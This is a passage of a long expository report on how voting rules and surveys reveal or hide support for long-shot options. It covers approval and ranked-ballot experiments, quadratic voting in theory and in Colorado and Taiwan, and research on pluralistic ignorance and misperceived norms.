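The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, designed and commissioned the survey, and one of the four researchers worked for the Center. The sponsor had an interest in high approval figures, but the results suggest it did not get them by steering respondents. About three-quarters of those who saw four names marked only one, although the question invited them to select all the candidates they wanted. Respondents also said they would be more likely to vote under plurality than under any of the alternatives.

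The results for the four-candidate list were:

| Candidate | Plurality vote | First place when ranking | Highest honest grade | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton (Democrat) | 47.7% | 46% | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| Donald Trump (Republican) | 40.5% | 39% | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Gary Johnson (Libertarian) | 8.3% | 11% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| Jill Stein (Green) | 3.5% | 4% | 6.5% | 11.5% |

Stein's approval was 8.0 percentage points above her plurality share. If everyone had voted for the candidate they graded highest, she would have gained about 3 of those points. The other 5 came from people who preferred another candidate or liked one equally. Johnson's approval was 12.4 points above his plurality share, and about 3.5 of those points came from people who graded him highest. Counting stated favourites instead of plurality votes would therefore close about 37% of Stein's gap and 29% of Johnson's.

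Desertion in the strict sense, voting for a candidate graded below another, explains less than that. Only 3.7% of these respondents did so. The gaps for Johnson and Stein add up to 20.4 points, so even if all of those voters had deserted one of the two, they would account for less than a fifth of that total. Most of the other voters who moved probably gave a minor and a major candidate the same top grade and then voted for the major one. On the nine-candidate list, 5.2% voted against their stated favourite.

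The 3.7% figure may be too low. The scale had only six grades, so someone who slightly preferred Stein to Clinton might have given both a 5. In the French data, the measured share of voters who had clearly chosen someone other than their favourite was 0.8% and 2.5% on the two three-grade scales and 8.8% on the 21-grade scale. The honest question also came last in the American survey, after each person had voted four times, so some may have adjusted their grades to match their votes.

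A survey vote also does not decide who wins, so voters have no need to desert a favourite to keep someone else out. In the real election, Johnson received about 3.3% and Stein about 1.1%, much less than in the survey. Igersheim and colleagues suggest that fear of wasting a vote may cause drops like this. If desertion caused the whole drop, it would explain about half of the gap between the two candidates' official votes and their approval totals. That estimate errs on the high side because it attributes every change between the survey and election day to desertion and counts voters with tied favourites as deserters.

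### Why ranking changed so little

Ranked-choice voting lets people safely put most long shots first, but first-place shares in this survey were very close to plurality shares. On the nine-candidate list, no candidate's two shares differed by more than about 1.5 points. Ranking can raise a long shot's first-place total only by bringing back supporters who voted for someone else under plurality, and the survey had few of them. On the longer list, 5.2% of respondents passed over their stated favourite under plurality, and 4.4% did so when ranking. The clearest sign of supporters returning is Johnson's rise from 8% under plurality to 11% under ranking on the shorter list. The ranked ballots' additional information is in the second and third places, which a table of first choices leaves out.

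Some people did not use the ranking as intended. On the longer list, about 2% put whichever of Clinton and Trump they disliked in their top three, perhaps because they feared that leaving the name off would not register their opposition.

Sanders's result depended heavily on the rule:

| Measure, nine candidates | Sanders | Clinton | Trump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 20.0% | 31.4% | 27.8% | Clinton wins |
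| Ranking, with three candidates left | 28% | 33% | 39% | Sanders goes out; Clinton beats Trump by 54% to 46% |
| Approval | 39.3% | 39.8% | 33.7% | Too close to call |
| Average score, 0 to 5 | 2.72 | 2.32 | 2.00 | Sanders wins |
| Average honest grade, 0 to 5 | 2.35 | 2.11 | 1.77 | Sanders comes first |

According to the honest grades, Sanders was the Condorcet winner. He would have beaten Clinton by 54% to 46% and Trump by 57% to 43%. This looks like the earlier example of a hundred voters, in which ranked-choice voting eliminated the compromise option. But Clinton narrowly beat Sanders on the ranked ballots, 51% to 49%, so the order of elimination cannot be the full explanation. The comparison of grades leaves out people who graded the two equally, while ranking makes them choose. If most of them ranked Clinton above Sanders, that could account for some of the difference.

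The list of candidates also affected approval totals. When the survey offered nine names instead of four, Stein's approval fell from 11.5% to 5.1% and Johnson's from 20.7% to 12.2%, as people who might have marked them marked others instead. Their average scores hardly changed, falling from 1.30 to 1.21 for Stein and from 1.59 to 1.50 for Johnson. A score therefore better reflects opinion of the option itself, whereas an approval total depends partly on what else is on the ballot.

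Score voting also distorts support. On average, respondents scored every candidate higher on the score ballot than in their honest answers. Stein's average on the longer list was 0.78 in the honest answers and 1.21 on the score ballot. Sanders gained more than Clinton or Trump. Igersheim and colleagues see this as a sign of people exaggerating their support for candidates on their own side.

### Narrow support and broad support

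The French experiments also show that extra marks help candidates whom many people like, often moderately, along with other candidates. Baujard and colleagues call these candidates "inclusive", and call a candidate "exclusive" if voters tend to feel strongly for or against them.

Le Pen and Sarkozy were the exclusive candidates of 2012. Their voters approved few other candidates. The average Sarkozy voter approved 2.07 candidates in total and the average Le Pen voter 2.41, compared with 3.30 for the average Mélenchon voter. About half of the people who graded Le Pen and Sarkozy gave them low grades, and more gave them high grades than middling ones. Bayrou, Mélenchon and Hollande received fewer low grades and many middling and high ones.

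Plurality voting favors exclusive candidates because it records only which candidate each voter chooses. A third of the electorate may like Bayrou, but he gets few votes if most of them slightly prefer someone else. Allowing negative grades hurts exclusive candidates further. Le Pen ranked fifth of ten when people graded from 0 to 2, but eighth when they graded from −1 to 1, because opponents could then express dislike, not just withhold support.

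The American data have a similar pattern. Of those who approved of Trump, 13% also approved of Sanders, but only 5% approved of Clinton. Of those who approved of Clinton, 52% also approved of Sanders. Clinton and Trump had the strongest supporters but also received many zeros, while Sanders's grades were spread more evenly over the scale.

Long shots can have either kind of support, and plurality voting treats the two kinds very differently. In 2002 Laslier and Vander Straeten estimated that 13.5% of French voters approved of Jean Saint-Josse, who campaigned for hunters and rural life, and 12.6% approved of Taubira. But Saint-Josse received 4.2% of the votes and Taubira 2.3%. His λ was 0.88, close to that of Jacques Chirac, the sitting president, which the researchers set at 1. People who approved of Saint-Josse often had him as their first choice, so he kept more of his support than Taubira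 did when voters could mark only one name.

The voting rule may also influence what kind of candidate voters see. Baujard and Lebon point out that under the French two-round system, a divisive candidate with a small but loyal following can reach the second round. Le Pen did so in 2017 with 21.30% of the first-round vote. The same campaign would probably fail under approval voting, so she would have a reason to run a different one, and the experiments cannot measure the support she would have then. Sanders's case is different because he was no longer a candidate in November 2016, so he did not face the attacks that a nominee would have faced that autumn.

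The no-stakes problem affects approval ballots as well as plurality ones. An extra mark has no consequences in an experiment, but in a real approval election, supporters of the expected winner who follow the leader rule mark nobody they like less. French participants approved between 2.2 and 3.2 candidates on average in the four experiments from 2002 to 2017, and only 11% to 26% of them marked a single name. In the American survey, people who marked anyone approved an average of 1.24 candidates when shown four names and 1.73 when shown nine. The second figure is close to the 1.6 marks per ballot in Fargo's real election with seven candidates, so the survey probably did not inflate approvals much. France has never used approval voting in a public election, so a similar check is impossible there.

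### Candidates who stay small under every rule

Some minor candidates gain little in absolute terms. Cheminade's support in 2012 rose thirteenfold, from 0.25% to 3.32%, but he was last under every rule. In the American survey, Darrell Castle of the small, conservative Constitution Party rose from 0.2% to 2.2% and was also last. Few voters favor such candidates in the first place, so removing the reasons to desert them cannot help much. They also lack the second-choice support that raised Joly and Hamon.

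Poutou is an intermediate case. His approval in 2012 was more than eleven times his official vote, about the same ratio as Joly's, but at 13.28% it was only the seventh highest. The gap in percentage points, 12 for Poutou and 24 for Joly, is a better guide to how many supporters a plurality count leaves out, because a ratio can be large when the official vote is tiny.

Grades show this support was also mild. On scales of 0 to 2 and 0 to 20, about 60% to 80% of participants gave the small candidates of 2012 low grades, and almost nobody gave them high ones. Even people who approved of them often gave them a middling grade.

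Voters may also know too little about a candidate to support them. A 2016 Gallup poll found that two-thirds of Americans did not know who Johnson and Stein were. Neither took part in the presidential debates, which required 15% support in national plurality polls. On an approval ballot, a voter who has never heard of a candidate leaves the same empty box as one who dislikes them.

The choice of scale can make unknown candidates look better or worse. Where the lowest grade was 0, people with no opinion and people who were opposed gave the same grade. On the scale from −1 to 1, people with no opinion could give a neutral 0, and the small candidates received many more such grades. Baujard and colleagues warn that a rule with negative grades could in principle elect someone hardly anybody knows, because well-known rivals attract more dislike. That did not come close to happening in 2012, because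 the small candidates also received many grades of −1.

In the 2022 online survey, Lebon and colleagues avoided part of this problem by separately asking for sincere opinions on a scale from 0 to 20. A blank on the approval ballot counted as disapproval, but a blank on this scale meant that the person had no opinion, so an analyst can average a candidate's scores among only the people who had one.

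## Quadratic voting and the strength of support

An approval total counts enthusiastic and reluctant supporters equally, and score voting lets people exaggerate their enthusiasm with almost no penalty. Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration by requiring n² credits to cast n votes for or against a proposal.

In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) argue for using quadratic voting in politics. They contend that majority rule gives everyone an equal chance to influence a decision but ignores how much each person has at stake, and that existing remedies, such as supermajority requirements and judicially protected rights, work badly.

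Suppose 60 people mildly oppose a proposal and 40 people want it three times as strongly. Majority voting rejects it by 60 to 40. If each opponent casts one vote and each supporter casts three, it passes by 120 to 60. This requires people who care three times as much to choose to buy three times as many votes.

### Why the price is a square

In the original design, voters buy votes with money, and the organisers later share the proceeds among the voters. Let v be what a voter would pay to get the result they prefer, and let q be how much one more vote raises the chance of getting it. Then n votes bring an expected benefit of v × q × n and cost n². At n votes, a little more voting power costs about 2n per vote, so the voter gains by buying more until 2n equals v × q, which makes the best number of votes v × q / 2.

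If one extra vote has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the outcome, a voter with $600 at stake should buy three votes for $9, and a voter with $200 at stake should buy one vote for $1. Votes are proportional to stakes, so the side with more at stake in total gets more votes.

If votes are not priced quadratically, the number people buy is not proportional to how much they have at stake. If n votes cost n dollars, a voter who values each vote at $6 keeps buying, while one who values each at 50 cents buys none. If n votes cost n³ dollars, a person with four times as much at stake buys only twice as many.

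The argument assumes that q is the same for every voter and doesn't change with the number of votes they buy. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, and separately Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang, examined what happens when voters also respond to one another. According to Casella and Sanchez's summary of this work in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (2019), the outcome approaches the one with the highest total value as the electorate grows, under plausible conditions, including that one voter's stake is unrelated to another's.

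### Money or an equal budget of credits

If people buy votes with money, the totals reflect wealth as well as strength of feeling, because $100 means less to a rich voter. Most practical versions therefore give everyone the same number of credits to divide among a list of issues. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting* recommends this version for setting budgets and priorities and for opinion polls. Weyl helped launch RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes quadratic voting and supplies software for it.

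A voter who pays with money and thinks a cause is hopeless can keep the money, but credits have no other use, so a voter with credits moves them to another issue on the list. The proof about total value covers only a single question and payment in money. Casella and Sanchez noted in 2019 that nobody had worked out how voters would respond to one another when one budget covers several decisions. Their simpler model, which Weyl suggested, leads directly to the problem with long shots.

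### How a fixed budget can hide a long shot

A voter has a budget B. For each issue k, let v(k) be how much the voter cares about it, n(k) the number of votes they cast on it, and q(k) how much one more vote raises the chance of the result they want. The quantity q(k) plays the role of the pivot probability in plurality voting. The voter wants to maximize the sum of v(k) × q(k) × n(k) over all issues, but the squares of the n(k) cannot add up to more than B.

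When credits are well spent, moving one from any issue to another brings no gain. A voter with n(k) votes on an issue pays about 2n(k) credits for the next one, so a single credit spent there is worth about v(k) × q(k) / 2n(k). This has to be equal across all the issues, which means that n(k) is proportional to v(k) × q(k). Using up the whole budget then gives

n(k) = √B × v(k) q(k) / √(Σ (v(j) q(j))²), summed over all issues j.

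Casella and Sanchez assume that a voter thinks they are equally likely to affect the result on every issue, so votes are proportional to strength of feeling alone. If that likelihood differs between issues, votes also depend on it.

Take a voter with 100 credits and two issues, one valued at 8 and the other at 6:

| What the voter believes | Votes on the issue valued at 8 | Votes on the issue valued at 6 | Credits spent |
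|---|---|---|---|
| A vote is equally likely to affect either result | 8 | 6 | 64 and 36 |
| The first result is a tenth as likely to be affected | 1.3 | 9.9 | 1.7 and 98.3 |

The voter cares more about the first issue in both cases. But in the second case, anyone reading the ballot would conclude that the other issue matters over seven times as much to the voter.

Rounding can make matters worse, because most software allows only whole votes. With 100 credits, the pessimistic voter does best to cast ten votes on the second issue, which leaves nothing for the long shot. With 99 credits, the same voter does best to cast nine votes on the second issue and four on the long shot.

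Organisers could partly correct the totals by also asking voters how likely they thought each result was. Dividing 1.3 and 9.9 by relative chances of 0.1 and 1 gives 13 and 9.9, which restores the original ratio of about 4 to 3. But the correction fails if the voter has rounded the long shot's chance down to zero.

Under quadratic voting, a vote for a proposal that is certain to pass has as little effect as a vote for one that is certain to fail, so voters cast few votes for either.

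A pessimist who ignores these beliefs and still casts 8 and 6 votes loses about 30% of the ballot's value to them. In an election with millions of voters, a single ballot is worth almost nothing to the voter, so people lose little by voting expressively, as under plurality. In a committee of forty, one ballot matters much more, so members have a stronger incentive to abandon an option they think unlikely to win.

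A survey with no decision attached removes this incentive. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2022), in *Who Cares?*, point out that the theory of quadratic voting assumes people want to influence policy, which is probably not their main reason for answering a survey. For a voter who only wants to express their views, q drops out of the formula, and they cast 8 and 6 votes again. But respondents who think politicians will act on the answers may still vote tactically.

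### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez compared quadratic voting with storable votes, a simpler method that Casella proposed in 2005. In the version they tested, each person has one regular vote on every proposal and one bonus vote to add to any proposal they choose, so they can show which issue matters most to them without giving up a regular vote.

In May 2016 the researchers recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that year's ballot. These would have restored bilingual classes, required state officers to report undocumented immigrants, lengthened teachers' wait for tenure and required public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was. One group of 306 then used storable votes, and another of 313 a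 simplified form of quadratic voting. For each proposition that passed, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting it.

In the simplified form, a person could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, each on a different proposition. A person who supported only one proposition therefore had half the total voting weight of someone who supported four.

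Both methods gave the same four results as majority voting. To see how often they might differ, the researchers simulated 10,000 elections for each method by redrawing voters at random from their samples. They also adjusted the draws so that opinion on the immigration proposition was similar in both sets. The averages over four assumptions about how people use their votes were:

| | Quadratic voting | Storable votes |
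|---|---|---|
| Elections in which a minority won at least one proposition | 38% | 29% |
| Share of the possible benefit achieved | 98% | 91% |
| Share that majority voting achieved with the same voters | 91% | 84% |
| Share of those minority-win elections with a lower total benefit | 17% | 22% |

Here the benefit is the number of points that people had given to the propositions on which they got their way, on a scale from 0% for random decisions to 100% for the best possible decisions. Few of the gains were statistically significant. A minority win is also not the same as a win for a long shot, because the researchers deliberately chose propositions that were unlikely to produce a landslide.

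The immigration proposition was by far the closest contest in the experiment, so a bonus vote there was most likely to affect the result. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that only about 4% of participants cast it there for that reason, while 63% put it on the proposition they cared about most. This suggests that people may abandon long shots less than the formula predicts, although none of these propositions was a long shot.

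The quadratic ballots hid weaker support in a different way, because many people did not vote on every proposition they had an opinion about. When the survey simply asked whether they were for or against, between 84% and 95% of the quadratic group gave an opinion on each proposition. But fewer than 10% then voted on all four, and 40% put all their voting power on one. According to the researchers' model, only 24% should have done this.

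If the quadratic ballot also included an ordinary vote on every proposition, it would show how many people support each one as well as how strongly. In Casella and Sanchez's unadjusted simulations, this addition reduced the share of elections with a minority win from 30% to 19%, and the share of those that reduced the total benefit from 31% to 18%. The average benefit hardly changed.

### Surveys with credits instead of rating scales

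Most opinion surveys ask people to rate their agreement on a Likert scale. Rating one policy highly doesn't limit how they rate the others, so they can claim to feel strongly about everything. Several experiments have tested whether giving people a budget of credits better measures how strongly they feel.

In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned American registered voters to a seven-point rating scale, a quadratic survey or both in turn. Between 1,048 and 1,095 people completed each version. The quadratic survey gave each person 100 credits to use on ten policies, including background checks for gun buyers, a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion.

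People voting with credits worked harder, and may have thought longer, than people using a rating scale. They took 132 seconds on average, compared with 102, and changed their answers five times instead of once. Among those who answered both ways, 13.1% gave the strongest possible rating to at least eight policies, but only 7.2% cast three or more votes on at least eight.

The researchers then asked which issues people would like to know more about in order to take action. In both groups, about 42% of those who strongly favoured a policy asked for information on it. Among the strong supporters who used quadratic voting, those who had cast only three votes for a policy were less likely to ask than those who had cast four or more, a difference that the top category of a rating scale cannot show.

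A budget can also hide people's support for a policy. One participant rated nearly every policy as important but voted on only three: the minimum wage, taxes on the wealthy and equal pay. From the quadratic ballot alone, an analyst could learn this person's priorities but not which other policies they supported.

Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues compared survey answers with donations, according to a summary by their research group, the Crowd Dynamics Lab. In one experiment, online participants rated causes that the government might fund or used quadratic voting to spend credits on them. They then said how much of a possible $35 lottery prize they would give to a charity for each cause. The quadratic votes matched the donations significantly better than the ratings did, and medium and large budgets of credits worked better than a small one. In preliminary results from a follow-up, voting with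 credits was not significantly better than rating when every vote had the same price or the budget had no limit. The method seems to need both the rising price and the fixed budget.

The most thorough test is *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024). In October 2018, 3,551 people from a representative panel of American adults were randomly assigned to one of three surveys about ten policies. The first used a rating scale, the second also asked how important each issue was to them, and the third used quadratic voting with 100 credits. Participants could then promise part of a $100 lottery prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them took a follow-up survey, in which they could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

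All three surveys predicted what people did, but the quadratic answers predicted it best overall. In the donation tasks they clearly outperformed the simple rating scale. In the later tasks their estimated link with behaviour was at least twice as strong as the rating scale's, though less precise because fewer people took part. The importance question strengthened the link by half at most, but in the later tasks the researchers could not rule out that it worked as well as credits.

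People who seemed to agree on an issue spent their credits differently. Nearly everyone strongly favoured equal pay on the rating scale, but women spent noticeably more votes on it than men. In the 2022 version of the study, large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported limits on federal spending, but their use of credits showed that Republicans cared more about them.

These findings apply only indirectly to policies thought unable to win, because the experiments did not vary how likely participants thought each policy was to pass. The experiments do not test whether people abandon such policies less often in a survey than in a binding vote. Donations are also an imperfect check on support for these policies, because people may give less to a cause they think is lost.

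Better information about strength of feeling may not change what politicians do. Bassetti, Chen and Dias's *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* describes a small pilot in Brisbane, Australia, that randomly assigned suburbs to a rating scale or a quadratic survey. City councillors received the results and then voted on the same ten issues. They tended to vote as citizens wished after both surveys. On a scale from 0 to 1, a one-point rise in citizens' support went with a rise of 0.71 in councillors' support after the ratings and 0.74 after the quadratic survey. That difference is far too small to detect with about 26 councillors. Some councillors may also have distrusted the surveys or followed their party's leaders.

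### Colorado's spending polls

Democrats in Colorado's legislature used quadratic voting from 2019 to 2023 to help decide which bills to fund. In 2019, legislators set aside about $40 million for bills that would cost more than $120 million. In 2018, each House Democrat cast 15 votes for 15 different bills. Chris Hansen, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, told The Colorado Sun (2019) that this produced a "big blob" of bills with about the same support.

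Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reported that 41 lawmakers received 100 tokens each to vote on 107 bills, so each could support at most 100 of them. Nobody used all their tokens on one bill, and many spread their votes widely. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin.

A low total can mean different things. A Republican's proposed tax credit for employer-assisted housing dropped out because it had no strong Democratic advocate. The poll could not record Republicans' support because they did not take part. A bill to modernise sales tax collection also ranked low, but party leaders funded it because they considered it too important to ignore.

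Two of the session's most important proposals, one asking voters to legalise sports betting and the other asking them to end certain tax refunds permanently, also received few votes. Hansen believed his colleagues had correctly judged that they didn't need to spend votes on bills that would get money anyway. The formula predicts this behaviour for sure winners, but a reader who saw only the totals would have mistaken it for indifference.

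By 2022 the Democrats in both chambers of Colorado's legislature and the Republicans in the Senate were using quadratic voting. That year a bill to expand a wildfire investigation team at a cost of $3 million a year passed the Senate unanimously but died in the House without another hearing. KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado's statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022) reports that its sponsor, Senator Kerry Donovan, blamed the poll and said the bill would probably have become law if it had ranked higher. The bill may have ranked low because legislators cared little about it, or because they assumed that such a popular bill was safe. Party leaders refused to release the results, so outsiders could not investigate either explanation.

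Hansen defended the secrecy, saying it protected members from pressure by colleagues and gave a truer picture of what they wanted to fund. Donovan replied that lobbyists knew when the poll took place and wrote to members just before it to ask for votes.

A conservative group sued over the poll, and Denver District Court ruled against the legislature in *Order re* (2024). The legislature's lawyers had called the poll a "momentary snapshot of support" for bills that still needed hearings and public votes. Judge David Goldberg ruled that setting priorities among bills was part of making policy, and that the poll broke the state's open meetings law. RadicalxChange, which ran the poll, had sent legislators only the totals and destroyed the individual ballots. According to The Colorado Sun, the ruling allows quadratic voting if lawmakers' votes are public.

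The dispute over whether the poll was a snapshot or a decision also affects how to interpret its results. Legislators have little reason to abandon a favourite bill in a poll that only records their preferences. But once they know that leaders use the ranking to allocate money, they have an incentive to consider which bills their votes can still affect. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* describes the polls as advisory and notes that leaders sometimes overrode them, which would have weakened that incentive but not removed it.

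RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* describes how some state agencies instead used the method in working groups, which heard arguments for each proposal before voting. A behavioural health group considered 19 proposals and found strong support for only one, to create a new state agency, which the governor later endorsed. The other 18 were set aside, and the account does not include the number of people who had supported them.

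### Taiwan's 99 credits

Taiwan's government has used quadratic voting in its Presidential Hackathon, a yearly contest for projects that improve public services. Members of the public help choose which entries advance, and each has 99 credits. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, promoted the choice of 99 as a way to make people look beyond their favourite. Nine votes for a friend's project use 81 credits and leave 18, enough for four votes on another project and one each on two more.

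Quadratic voting lets minor entries pick up votes that a single-choice ballot would deny them. But Quarfoot and colleagues found that surprisingly few people in their survey cast zero votes on an issue, and suspected that some had bought a vote on a subject they felt neutral about just to use up their credits. A single vote is therefore weak evidence of support for an option unlikely to win. Organisers could reduce the problem by letting people buy fractions of votes or save credits for later.

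### Objections and replies

Critics worry that groups can get around the squared price by cooperating. Suppose four people each have 100 credits and a different favourite cause. Acting alone, each casts ten votes for their own cause. If they all agree to spend 25 credits on each of the four causes, every cause receives five votes from each person, or 20 in total. The deal doubles the votes for each cause without using more credits, and a group of a hundred could multiply them by ten in the same way.

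A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias replied that ordinary voting gives people even more reason to collude. If four people each have one vote on each cause, a deal raises each cause's support from one vote to four. The reader described political parties as an open form of this cooperation. A secret ballot makes deals hard to enforce because nobody can check that the others kept their word. Colorado's ruling would remove that safeguard among legislators.

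False identities create a similar problem. If voters pay with money, a person who splits $100 among four accounts can buy 20 votes instead of 10. If every account comes with its own 100 credits, four accounts give 40 votes. That is four times the influence of one account, the same advantage a person with four accounts would have in an ordinary election. Quadratic voting with credits therefore needs the same identity checks as any other ballot. Colorado's organisers sent each legislator a personal link.

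Some people object that quadratic voting rewards fanatics, who could buy influence instead of persuading the majority. Posner, in *Quadratic voting*, replies that votes soon become too expensive for this to make much difference. He adds that minorities who cannot win under majority rule often turn to strikes, boycotts and protest marches, and that buying votes would be a less disruptive way to be heard.

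The choice of agenda is a harder problem when measuring support. Suppose the organisers add a third issue, valued at 10, to the earlier example with equal chances. The voter's best ballot changes from 8 and 6 votes to about 5.7, 4.2 and 7.1. Recorded support for the first two issues falls by almost a third, although the voter values them as much as before. Whoever writes the list can therefore reduce a long shot's total by adding popular causes. The ratio between the first two issues stays at 4 to 3, so comparisons within one list are more reliable than comparisons between lists. Credits also cannot show that one person cares more about politics in general than another, because everyone has the same budget.

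Many people find quadratic voting difficult. In the study by Cavaillé and colleagues, 6% of participants dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1% for the others, even though the quadratic survey opened with a 90-second video explaining the rules. Quarfoot and colleagues found similar completion rates for the quadratic and ratings surveys, 65% and 68%, but participants liked the quadratic survey slightly less, giving it 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5. Some complained that the credit budget kept them from saying how they really felt.

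Software can do the arithmetic, as it did in Colorado, where Hansen said that some lawmakers "had to remind themselves what a square was". But voters must still decide how much one cause matters to them compared with another. Colorado's Senate Democrats avoided this in 2019 by ranking their favourite bills instead. Senator Rachel Zenzinger, who led the Senate's appropriations committee, said afterwards that ranking had been more straightforward and had led to a similar outcome.

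## Support hidden by beliefs about what others think

A committee member who thinks nobody else favours an idea may never propose it. If a colleague proposes it, the member may say nothing in the discussion and raise her hand with what she takes to be the majority. Even if half the committee agreed with her, changing the ballot would not tell her so.

If the others who agree with her make the same mistake, the committee is in a state of pluralistic ignorance. Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means misstating one's own view because of social pressure. Either can occur without the other. Employees who praise the director's plan to his face, while knowing that their colleagues dislike it too, are falsifying their preferences but are not mistaken about each other's views. People who have never discussed a subject may be honest about their own opinions and still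 guess wrong about everyone else's.

Hiding one's own views and misjudging those of others often occur together, because everyone who hides a view gives others false evidence of what people think. In the late Soviet Union, many people opposed the regime but believed that others supported it. Even after a secret ballot, people learn what others think only if someone publishes the count.

### How one person can change the count

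Suppose all ten members of a committee privately favour a proposal, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. Two members need to hear one other person first. The remaining eight need to hear two, three, four and so on up to nine others, respectively. Nobody is willing to speak first, so the minutes record no support.

Now one of the two members who needed a single ally speaks anyway, and the other joins her. The member who needed two allies then speaks, and so on until all ten have spoken. Recorded support goes from zero to ten, although nobody's opinion of the proposal has changed.

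A small change in one member's threshold can break the chain. If the member who needed two allies had needed three, only two members would have spoken. An observer would report 20% support in that committee and 100% in the original one, although every member of both privately supports the option. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed such chains in 1978, and Kuran later used them to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised so many people.

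### Willingness to pay for climate action

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. They also asked each person how many out of 100 people in their country would be willing to. Worldwide, 69% said they would give, but the average guess was 43%. The average guess was too low in every country.

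People who guessed that a larger share of others would pay were also more willing to pay. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance of saying yes. If the guess caused this entire difference, correcting the average error of 26 points would raise the share of people willing to pay by about 12 percentage points. The real effect is probably smaller, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so their own willingness may also influence their guess.

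The gap is harder to interpret because respondents can say yes to an interviewer without paying anything. Their answers are still informative: in an American sample, people who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity than people who said no. But some respondents may have been guessing how many of their fellow citizens would really pay, in which case their estimate of 43% may not be too low.

### Married men in Saudi Arabia

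In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested whether correcting people's beliefs about what others think changes what they do. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. The men attended in groups of 30 from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group agreed, even though the researchers rewarded accurate guesses.

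The researchers then told half the men how many people in their group had agreed. At the end, each man could either take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching app. About 32% of the informed men chose the app, compared with 23% of the others. The increase came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The study was too small to show whether more of the wives had found work.

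In a national survey of about 1,500 married men, 82% agreed with the same statement and 92% underestimated how many others did. To check whether the men were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, the researchers gave some participants a list of policy statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so no answer revealed a person's view of any one statement. Half of these lists, in effect, included the statement about women's work, and the difference in the average count implied 80% support. The men had therefore apparently been honest about their own views. Men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives made much smaller errors in estimating others' support.

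*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working. The pattern differed markedly for questions about how mothers' work affects the family. People with strong reservations can still agree with a broad statement that women should be allowed to work, so a published percentage may suggest more agreement than there is.

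### Candidates whom other people supposedly won't elect

Voters may abandon a candidate they like because they expect other people's prejudice to defeat that candidate. Bateson's *Strategic Discrimination* recounts how Democratic insiders told Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for governor of Michigan, that they were not racist themselves but thought people in other parts of the state were, so he could not win.

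Bateson showed 1,947 American adults three imaginary candidates for governor and randomly varied the race and gender on each profile. Participants called white men "very electable" 37% of the time, white women 32.5% and Black women 30.4%. The figure for Black men was 35%, but their difference from white men could be due to chance. Some participants were probably expressing their own prejudice, which the experiment could not fully separate from their predictions about others. But participants guessed, on average, that 47% of other Americans would not vote for a woman as president, far more than say so in surveys.

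Kato, Lu and Endo (2025), in *The Preference-Expectation Gap in Support for Female Candidates*, showed 1,803 Japanese voters pairs of imaginary candidates and asked which was more desirable and which was more likely to win. Participants preferred women on average, but expected men to win by a margin of about 3 points. A second experiment with 2,406 people found a similar gap, which was wider among women and among people with liberal views on gender roles. The researchers did not test whether these expectations changed anyone's vote.

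Correcting expectations about elections seems harder than correcting beliefs about opinions in Riyadh. When Bateson told participants how few Americans were biased against female and Black candidates, their ratings did not change. Showing them a path to victory did help, for example by describing a Black woman who had won a mostly white district that leaned towards Donald Trump.

Evidence from election results was more effective in *Pragmatic bias impedes women's access to political leadership* (Corbett, Voelkel and colleagues, 2022). Democratic primary voters became more willing to vote for women after reading evidence that women win as much support as men in general elections. Voelkel told Stanford News (2022) that telling people what others do may be more persuasive than telling them what others think. The Saudi men may have wanted only their neighbours' approval, while a primary voter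 needs other people to turn out and vote the same way.

### Asking two questions

Organisers can look for pluralistic ignorance by asking people what they want and what they think others want, as Kato and colleagues did. They can then publish both results. If 60% want a proposal and the average guess is 30%, everyone learns that the group has underestimated support for it. Asking only what people want shows how much support there is, but not whether members already knew.

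The answers have to be secret, or people may falsify the first one. In a small group, secrecy can fail even when nobody signs a ballot, because a unanimous result reveals how every member voted. The list method from the Saudi survey protects people better, but it needs hundreds of participants to give a usable estimate.

People may also answer carelessly or say what sounds good. The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, gives them a reason to be honest even though nobody can check their answers. Everyone states their own view and predicts how the group will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions. Their own answer scores the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share, so it scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

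Suppose members think a proposal is equally likely to have 60% or 20% support. A supporter should treat her own view as evidence and put the chance of 60% support at three-quarters, since supporters are three times as common in that case. She therefore predicts 50% support on average. An opponent puts the chance at one-third and predicts about 33%. The scores below assume that everyone answers honestly, and they use a geometric mean for the average prediction, as in Prelec's formula.

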